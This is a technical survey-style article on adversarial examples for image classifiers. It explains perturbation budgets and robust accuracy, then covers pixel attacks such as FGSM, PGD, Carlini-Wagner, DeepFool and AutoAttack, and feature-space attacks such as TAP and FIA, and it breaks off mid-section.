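# Adversarial attacks and defences that perturb the pixels or embeddings of image models, and how to judge whether a new one is novel

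## Images, embeddings and adversarial noise

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of it concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "truck". An attacker alters the picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation, usually written δ. A defence is meant to keep the label correct despite the perturbation.

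By 2004, spammers could already evade simple spam classifiers by padding their messages with innocent words. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would turn each label into "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a short explanation based on linear models and derived a fast attack from it. Others have since objected to the explanation, but it is still the easiest introduction to the subject.

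### Pixels and embeddings

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, are 32 × 32 pixels, so each one is a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger models, has 150,528 numbers.

A deep network computes its answer in stages, and one can cut the computation in two:

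f(x) = h(g(x))

The first part, the encoder g, turns the pixels into a vector g(x), called the embedding (also the features or activations). The second part, the output layer h, turns the embedding into one score per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) built a classifier with a clear split between the two. They used the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, as g and trained only a small network h on top. In most classifiers, one can choose where to make the split, because any internal layer produces an embedding and h is then whatever comes after it.

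Individual entries of an embedding may mean little. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit of a layer, then the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. They judged both sets equally coherent by eye, and concluded that the vector as a whole carries the information. Many researchers later used distance between embeddings as a proxy for visual similarity. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial examples undermine this practice, because two images that no person can tell apart may belong to different classes in the network's representation.

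A perturbation δ of the pixels moves the embedding by g(x + δ) − g(x), and each layer can stretch the movement that reaches it. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on this stretch for AlexNet's eight main layers, ranging from 2.75 to 11. The product of these limits, nearly 800,000, is an upper limit on the stretch across all eight layers. A low limit would rule out small adversarial perturbations, but a high one doesn't prove that they exist, because the stretch for real images may be far below it.

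The terminology is unsettled. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent-space attacks" for attacks that manipulate a model's internal embeddings. But a latent code is usually the compressed vector from which a generative model's decoder rebuilds an image, rather than an embedding inside the classifier under attack.

### The definition and the budget

Write c(x) for the true label of x, and x′ = x + δ for the altered image. Three definitions of an adversarial example are in circulation, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set them side by side:

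- the prediction changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- the prediction is wrong for the altered image: f(x′) ≠ c(x′);
- the prediction differs from the true label of the original: f(x′) ≠ c(x).

They differ when the classifier was already wrong about x, or when δ is so large that the picture shows something else. For an accurate classifier and a small δ, they are nearly the same. Benchmarks generally use the last one.

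"Small" needs a number. The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and a norm says how to measure it. For p ≥ 1 the ℓp norm is

‖δ‖p = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 2, the ℓp norm is Euclidean length. As p approaches infinity, it becomes the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single entry. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the nonzero entries of δ. An attacker with a small ℓ0 budget can therefore change only a few entries, but can change those as much as the range allows.

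The norm determines which perturbations are allowed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the customary ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to eight brightness steps. Changing every value by eight steps gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The customary ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. Within it, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or every value by about 0.009, which is a little over two steps. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and budget.

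### What the attacker knows and wants

The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by how much of the model's output the attacker can see: its scores, only its final label, or nothing. In the last case, called a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, hoping it also works on the target. Guo and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters.

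In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the surprising result that perturbations computed for one network can also fool others. They perturbed a test set of handwritten digits so that one small network misclassified every image. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same data, misclassified 26.2% of those images, and one trained on entirely separate data misclassified 5.9%. When they enlarged the perturbations by about half, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%.

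An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the model must output a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, targeted attacks appear to need only modestly more distortion, and the difference shrinks as images grow larger.

### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) spells out the ideal version, in which an image counts only if no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. The result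 is an upper bound on the ideal robust accuracy, because adding a better attack can only lower it.

The two accuracies can lie very far apart. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ = 8/255. The attack success rate, the other figure that papers commonly give, is the share of initially correct images that the attack spoils. If both figures cover the same images,

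robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The usual yardstick for defences is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, against every model. In a study of 186 of its models, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these averages (CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs):

| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
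|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust model in the first row reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. By the formula above, the attacks still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on the same images, so the robustness also lowers clean accuracy by almost six points.

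### Why adversarial noise is not random noise

Image classifiers still work on pictures with ordinary camera noise. A linear example shows why a perturbation of the same size can do much more harm when an attacker chooses it.

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, and chooses between two classes by the score's sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all inputs. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker changes the score most by moving every input by ε, with δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ) to raise the score or δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ) to lower it. Every term in the sum then has the same sign, so the size of the total change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

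For example, a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 inputs. If each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, and the worst-case change is ε times that sum, or about 0.96.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by the same ε, the terms mostly cancel. The change in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 0.031 × 0.554, or about 0.017. This is about 55 times smaller than the worst case. The chosen noise would easily flip the classification of an image with a score of 0.5, while random noise would need a fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations to do the same.

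The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072, which is the largest the ratio can be with that many inputs. Uneven weights reduce it somewhat. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ limit on δ stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, while the change in the score can grow in proportion to that number, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root relationship also holds for nonlinear classifiers such as deep networks, up to constant factors and with high probability, when the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another) is flat or nearly flat. In d dimensions, noise in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label. An attacker confined to a random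 subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation √(d/m) times the minimum, which is only ten times the minimum when the subspace has one per cent of the dimensions. Measurements on four network–dataset pairs matched this second formula to within about 10% on average.

Experiments on digits also showed that adversarial noise does far more damage than random noise of similar size. One of the small networks tested by Szegedy and colleagues had a test error of 2%. Adversarial noise with an average size of 0.062 raised the error to 100%, while Gaussian noise of size 0.06 raised it to only 2.2%. With Gaussian noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

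Training on random noise also does little to protect a classifier against adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of size ε in every pixel, then attacked the classifiers with a method they had developed. The error was 86.2%, only slightly below the 89.4% of a network with no such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%, but that figure comes from a single quick attack, so it is little evidence of how the network would do against stronger ones.

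Adversarial perturbations must be a tiny fraction of all perturbations, since otherwise, as *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues, a few samples of random noise would find one. Recent measurements suggest that they still fill broad regions, rather than the scattered pockets Szegedy and colleagues pictured, which are everywhere but hard to hit, like the rational numbers among the reals. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from 100 CIFAR-10 test images and looked for the nearest decision boundary, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In an ordinary network, the perturbations became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions between these. Random noise misses such regions because a random direction in 3,072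 dimensions has, on average, only 1.6% of its squared length in any given 50 of them.

It is more doubtful that linearity *causes* adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network is not a single linear piece between an image and its adversarial counterpart, and that it bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the literal version of the 2014 explanation, but not against the √d result, which needs a fairly flat boundary rather than a linear network. Salvatore and colleagues propose a different cause: the inputs that a standard network confidently labels "cat" extend in roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural pictures of a class, so every image is close to an input that the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, robust accuracy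 rose as the dimension of this set fell, which is consistent with the proposal but doesn't prove it.

### Many methods, and how to tell them apart

RobustBench's maintainers count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is still unclear which approaches really work. It is often just as unclear which approaches are distinct from one another. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Among those that adjust how the attacker uses the gradient, an established method with a momentum term had an average success rate of 38.3% across thirteen models and defences. Four later methods in the same group scored 31.4%, 32.3%, 36.3% and 38.3%. A method's success rate does not show whether its idea is new.

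Labelling a method "pixel" or "embedding" is not enough to show whether it is new. Any change to the pixels can also change the embedding, and an attacker may edit pixels solely to move g(x). A defender may also add noise directly to g(x), without a corresponding image. Methods can have identical components under different names, or share a name but differ in what they alter, what they aim at and what they assume about the opponent. Judging novelty therefore requires deciding when a new attack or defence differs in substance from earlier ones, and what evidence would show that it does.

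## Attacks that optimise noise on the pixels

The oldest and largest family of attacks adjusts δ directly, one number per pixel value, to search for a perturbation that fools the classifier. The attacker limits the size of δ with a norm on the pixels and judges success only by the classifier's output. The embedding also changes, but the attack doesn't refer to it.

### Two problem statements

An attacker would like a confident wrong answer and a small δ, and usually has to trade one for the other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, split the field by how attacks settle this trade-off. A fixed-budget attack solves

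maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here y is the true label and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to y. A minimum-norm attack instead solves

minimise ‖δ‖p subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

For each image, a fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails, so papers report a success rate at a stated ε. A minimum-norm attack produces a distance for each image, and papers report the mean or median distance (the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed). The success rate at ε is the share of images with a distance of at most ε, so one minimum-norm run gives the success rate at every budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each ε.

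### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument, is the simplest fixed-budget attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

If the loss were linear, its gradient ∇L would take the place of the weights w in the earlier linear example, and this single step would be the best possible attack. The step is also the best possible attack on logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss accurately only near x, and a full step of ε may go well beyond that region.

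Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π clips each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the valid range. This is the basic iterative method (BIM), which many papers call I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one brightness level per iteration and ran ten iterations when ε was eight levels. On an ImageNet classifier, FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest ε they tried, but larger values barely reduced it further until ε reached 32, when the noise badly damaged the picture. BIM's perturbations were finer and fooled the classifier more often.

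They also made a targeted version, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The targeted version picks the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability and steps *down* the gradient of that label's loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from x. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the only difference from BIM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that many papers run I-FGSM with α = ε/T for T steps, which makes clipping to the budget redundant because the total can never exceed ε. PGD needs the projection Π because it starts off-centre and allows larger steps. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length,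 and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

A random start takes one line of code. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, contributed more through the argument they built around it. They wrote robust training as a single problem,

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, so that every fixed-budget attack is an attempt at the inner maximum. To see how hard the inner problem is, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would find much better ones.

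### Two steps of PGD by hand

Take an image with two grey pixels, u and v, and suppose that the classifier is right whenever the following score is positive:

s(u, v) = 4.6 − 8u − 5.5v + 10uv

The original image is (0.50, 0.40), with a score of 0.40. The ℓ∞ budget is ε = 0.10, so u may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and v from 0.30 to 0.50. The loss is −s, and its gradient is (8 − 10v, 5.5 − 10u).

FGSM computes a gradient of (4.0, 0.5) at the original image. Both entries are positive, so it raises both pixels by 0.10, to (0.60, 0.50). The score is then 0.05, and the classifier is still right.

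For PGD, let α = 0.06 and suppose the random start is (0.52, 0.35), with a score of 0.335.

1. The gradient is (4.5, 0.3), so both pixels rise by 0.06, to (0.58, 0.41). This point is within the budget, and the projection leaves it alone. The score is now 0.083.
2. The gradient is (3.9, −0.3), so u rises and v falls, giving (0.64, 0.35). Since u may not exceed 0.60, the projection moves the point to (0.60, 0.35). The score is −0.025, and the classifier is wrong.

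The final perturbation is δ = (0.10, −0.05). FGSM failed because the best direction for v reverses once u passes 0.55, and a single step can't account for that. A third PGD step would reach (0.60, 0.30), where the score is −0.05, the lowest within the budget.

### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient in I-FGSM with a running sum of past gradients:

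gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

This is MI-FGSM, which reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the sum.

Dong and colleagues wanted attacks that transfer better. By their account, I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient so closely that the result can overfit the surrogate and fail on other models. The table gives their success rates alongside those that Wang and colleagues measured in 2026. The last column is the published thirteen-model average, recalculated without the surrogate. The models and targets differ between columns, so success rates are only comparable within a column.

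| Attack | 2017: surrogate (Inception v3) | 2017: one target (Inception v4) | 2026: surrogate (ResNet-50) | 2026: mean of twelve targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 99.9% | 33.1% |

In both experiments, taking more steps made the attack much stronger on the surrogate but weaker on the other networks, and adding momentum more than reversed this weakening. In 2017, MI-FGSM from the same surrogate still succeeded at most 15.2% of the time against networks with a defence. Dong and colleagues then attacked several surrogates at once by averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. With these methods they won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at that year's NIPS conference.

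Many later attacks keep this loop and change only how they compute the gradient. NI-FGSM, for example, computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image, at xₜ + αμgₜ. Variance tuning adds a correction equal to the average gradient around x minus the gradient at x.

### The smallest perturbation that works

The attack with which Szegedy and colleagues turned photographs into "ostriches" was a minimum-norm attack. They minimised c‖δ‖₂² plus the cross-entropy for the target label, using a standard optimiser called L-BFGS, and repeated the run to find a good constant c. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept that structure, moved c to the other term, and chose a different loss:

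minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ )

Z stands for the logits and t for the target label. While another class has a higher logit than t, the second term is positive and pushes the image towards t. With κ = 0, the push ends once t's logit equals the highest of the others. A larger κ requires t's logit to exceed the others by a margin. A binary search looks for the smallest c for which the attack still succeeds.

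Carlini and Wagner explain that cross-entropy works badly for this purpose because its gradient changes so much as the image moves. Near an image the network classifies confidently, the loss is almost flat, so c has to be enormous for δ to move at all. After a small move, the gradient grows exponentially, and the enormous c makes the loss outweigh the term that keeps δ small. They measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a factor of about half a million.

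They also removed the need to clip pixels, by writing the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimising over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. This change of variables is a distinctive part of the attack, but their own comparison gives it little credit. On handwritten digits with random targets, the mean ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with ordinary projection. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss, with tanh in both cases, cut the distance from 4.35 to 3.47. Of the three optimisers they tried, all found equally good solutions and one, Adam, was simply faster. The change that mattered was the loss.

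Their attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Some of their perturbations were so small that rounding pixels to whole brightness steps could undo them, so they added a final search over rounded values.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had published the year before, replaces the constant c and the general-purpose optimiser with geometry. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is

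δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. In the earlier linear example, an image with a score of 0.5 needs a length of 0.90. For a deep network, DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one at the current image, jumps to the boundary of the approximation, and repeats until the label changes. When there are many classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with each of the others and heads for the nearest. It finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02, to land across the boundary and not on it.

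On one CIFAR-10 network in 2015, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and needed perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. Szegedy and colleagues' method took over 50 seconds and needed 2.4%, while FGSM took 0.18 seconds and needed 12%. DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

### APGD and AutoAttack

PGD leaves the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed this with Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step as it goes. The step size starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm reviews it after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves it in either of two cases:

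- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss;
- the last review left the step size alone, and the best loss so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes the search from the best image found so far. It also includes a momentum term, but Croce and Hein gave ordinary PGD the same term in their comparisons, and they identify the adaptive step size as the new part.

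They separately proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's difference, and the denominator is new. Suppose the logits are 10, 7 and 2, with the true class first. The true class then has a probability of about 95%, and the DLR is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the network's labels nor the DLR, but it brings the true class's probability within about e⁻³⁰⁰ of 1. A computer rounds that gap to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes and an attack that follows it stalls.

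Robust accuracy for one published CIFAR-10 defence was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 41.16% under APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy. Changing to the adaptive step lowered this to 54.00%, and then changing to the untargeted DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

These results qualify the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. For their own CIFAR-10 network, the stronger attacks lowered robust accuracy only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, about what the conjecture would suggest. But the conjecture concerns the maxima of a given loss, and on some networks changing the loss strengthens an attack far more than improving the search does.

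AutoAttack, the ensemble behind the RobustBench leaderboard, runs four attacks with fixed settings: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack. FAB is a minimum-norm attack similar to DeepFool, with an added bias towards the original image. Square Attack uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

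Using varied attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. On one model, FAB left robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as the clean accuracy, while the two versions of APGD left 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack left 20.44%, and all four together left 18.50%. When a gradient-free attack beats gradient-based ones, the likely cause is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but doesn't eliminate the adversarial examples.

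### Attacks that use only scores or labels

Square Attack is a score-based attack, so it needs only the classifier's output scores. It tries a random change within the budget, queries the model, and keeps the change if it increases the classifier's loss. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

A decision-based attack uses only the model's final label, which shows which side of the decision boundary a point is on but not how far away the boundary is. One approach is to start with an image that the model already misclassifies and move towards the original, accepting only moves that keep the label wrong. Along a straight line between the two images, a binary search can locate a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the distance in ten queries. The rest of the effort goes into finding a direction in which the boundary is closer to the original. Because decision-based attacks start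 with a misclassified image and then shrink the perturbation, they are naturally minimum-norm.

### Changing only a few pixels

An ℓ0 budget limits the number of changed pixels. This count has no useful gradient, so attacks need another way to choose which pixels to change. An early attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), uses the gradients of the logits to find the pair of pixels that would most raise the target class and lower the others, changes them, and repeats. Carlini and Wagner instead narrowed the set of pixels by running their ℓ2 attack, freezing the pixels that contributed least, and repeating on the rest until the attack failed. JSMA counts each colour channel separately, whereas Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its channels change, so the same ℓ0 figure can mean different budgets.

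Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the perturbation to a single pixel. Each candidate perturbation consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack searches by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, here 400, creates a new one for each by combining others at random, and keeps the better of the two. It needs only the model's class probabilities. An attack runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries, whereas a 32 × 32 image has some 17 billion possible single-pixel changes.

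The success rates in 2017 were 22.6% to 35.2% on three CIFAR-10 networks, and 16.04% on AlexNet with ImageNet photographs. The same paper reports 63.5% to 72.9% on another version of the CIFAR-10 test set, but that version already contained images with blurring, rotation and random bad pixels. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may withstand this one, and vice versa, so neither test can replace the other. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies and found that differential evolution still dominates, and that the research relies too much on small datasets and uses little standard evaluation.

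### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks above compute a new δ for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced a single v, within the budget, that changes the classifier's label on most natural images. The method goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change the label, the method uses DeepFool to compute the smallest addition that would take x + v across the boundary, adds it to v, and projects the result back into the budget. Once v is computed, attacking a new image takes one addition and no access to the model.

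Later work varied what the attacker needs to build v. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) builds it directly against a black-box model, whereas earlier black-box versions computed it on a surrogate. Mopuri and colleagues needed no training images, because they chose v to maximise the average activations at several layers of the network. Their perturbation is applied to the pixels and bounded by a pixel norm, but it is optimised on internal activations. It therefore falls outside this family, which is defined by success at the output.

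### The standard tools in 2025 and 2026

White-box tests still commonly start with PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack for defences. AutoAttack is the usual standard for comparing robust classifiers, but Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. It also isn't tailored to how a particular defence works.

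Researchers usually build transfer attacks on MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues use it as the default optimiser when they test new losses, image transformations and combinations of surrogates, with ε = 16/255, ten steps and α = 1.6/255. FGSM is now used mainly as a quick baseline. For minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues set a common query limit and rank methods by how close they come to the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. They also found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, so a comparison has to state both the algorithm and the code it used.

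## Attacks that use an embedding

Researchers use the terms "embedding attack", "feature-space attack" and "latent-space attack" for methods that have little in common. Mopuri and colleagues added a limited amount of noise to the pixels, but chose it for its effect on internal activations. Other attackers limit the change to the activations but not to the pixels, search through a generator's latent code, or add noise to g(x) without producing an image. These methods differ in which variable the attacker optimises, in which space the attacker limits the change, and where the attacker measures success.

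| Family | Variable | Limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | pixels | pixels | output |
| Feature-loss attack | pixels | pixels | embedding |
| Activation-bounded attack | pixels | embedding | output |
| Latent-code attack | generator's latent code | latent code, pixels or a similarity score | usually output |
| Direct embedding perturbation | embedding | embedding | output |

A feature-loss attack is PGD with a different loss, and an activation-bounded attack is PGD with a different constraint. A latent-code attack changes the variable being optimised, and often the constraint too. All three produce an image that the attacker can submit like any other. Direct embedding perturbation produces no image, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals while it runs.

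### Pushing the embedding away

The simplest feature-loss attack solves

maximise d(g(x + δ), g(x)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where d is a distance, such as Euclidean distance. The attacker backpropagates from the chosen layer to the pixels and never uses the output layer h or the label. The hope is that different networks learn similar features, so that an image with badly distorted features in the surrogate will also confuse the target.

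At δ = 0, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero. An attack that starts from the original image would never move. It needs a random start, a second loss, or an adversarial example from another attack.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, used a second loss. Their attack, TAP, maximises

L(x′, y) + λ · Σ ‖T(gₖ(x′)) − T(gₖ(x))‖₂ + η · Σ |(w ∗ δ)ᵢ|

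The first term in TAP's objective is the cross-entropy, which measures success at the output. The second measures success in the embedding by adding up the distances at many layers k. T first replaces each activation by its square root (keeping the sign), so that a few large activations don't dominate the sum. The third term averages the perturbation over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods and rewards averages far from zero. This favours smooth perturbations, because noise that flips sign from one pixel to the next largely cancels out.

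Zhou and colleagues argued that the gradient of the output loss shrinks on its way back through a deep network, and that a loss at an intermediate layer gives the attacker a stronger signal. Their results fit this account. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, TAP cut the accuracy of Inception v4 from 97.6% to 22.1%, while BIM left it at 67.7% and MI-FGSM at 47.3%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, TAP was slightly weaker than BIM, leaving accuracy at 28.1% compared with 24.5%. VGG-16 has relatively few layers, and Zhou and colleagues found its output gradients several orders of magnitude larger than those of the deeper networks, so adding the intermediate loss was less useful.

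The intermediate level attack (ILA), from *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), refines an adversarial example produced by another attack. The first attack moves the image's embedding in some direction, and ILA adjusts the pixels to move it further in that direction. ILA favours movement in that direction over a larger movement in a different one.

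One weakness of plain Euclidean distance between feature maps is that it depends on where the object is in the image. Convolutional features keep the image's spatial arrangement, so if the object moves a little to the left, its features move too, and the distance may be large although the content is the same. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) gives this as a reason to compare the statistics of feature maps instead.

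The other weakness is that distance treats all features and all directions alike. Suppose an embedding has three features, a, b and c, and the true class's score is 0.8a − 0.6b. Raising c by 3 moves the embedding a distance of 3 but doesn't change the score. Lowering a by 1 and raising b by 1 moves it a distance of 1.41 and cuts the score by 1.4. The opposite move covers the same distance but makes the classifier more confident in the true class.

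### Weighting the features that matter

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) of Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the distance with a weighted sum:

minimise Σ Δⱼ · gⱼ(x′) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The weight Δⱼ estimates how much feature j supports the true class. In the example above, the weights would be proportional to 0.8, −0.6 and 0, so the attack would lower a, raise b and ignore c. For a real network, the attack works as follows:

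1. It makes 30 copies of the original image and blanks out a random 30% of the pixels in each (10% when the targets have a defence).
2. For each copy, it computes the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the features at one chosen layer.
3. It adds up the 30 gradients and scales the sum to unit length, which gives Δ.
4. It runs MI-FGSM on the pixels with the weighted sum as the loss.

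The random blanks are meant to filter the weights. Wang, Guo and colleagues reasoned that gradients belonging to the object would persist across the blanked copies of the image, while gradients specific to the surrogate would vary and cancel out in the average. They compared three losses, which used plain distance, weights from the unaltered image alone, and weights averaged over the copies. Attacks using the averaged weights transferred far better than the other two in every case.

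They also ran FIA against two earlier feature-loss attacks. NRDM uses plain Euclidean distance. FDA lowers the features that are above the average across channels and raises those below it, which is a crude guess at importance. These are the success rates on Inception v4 from two surrogates:

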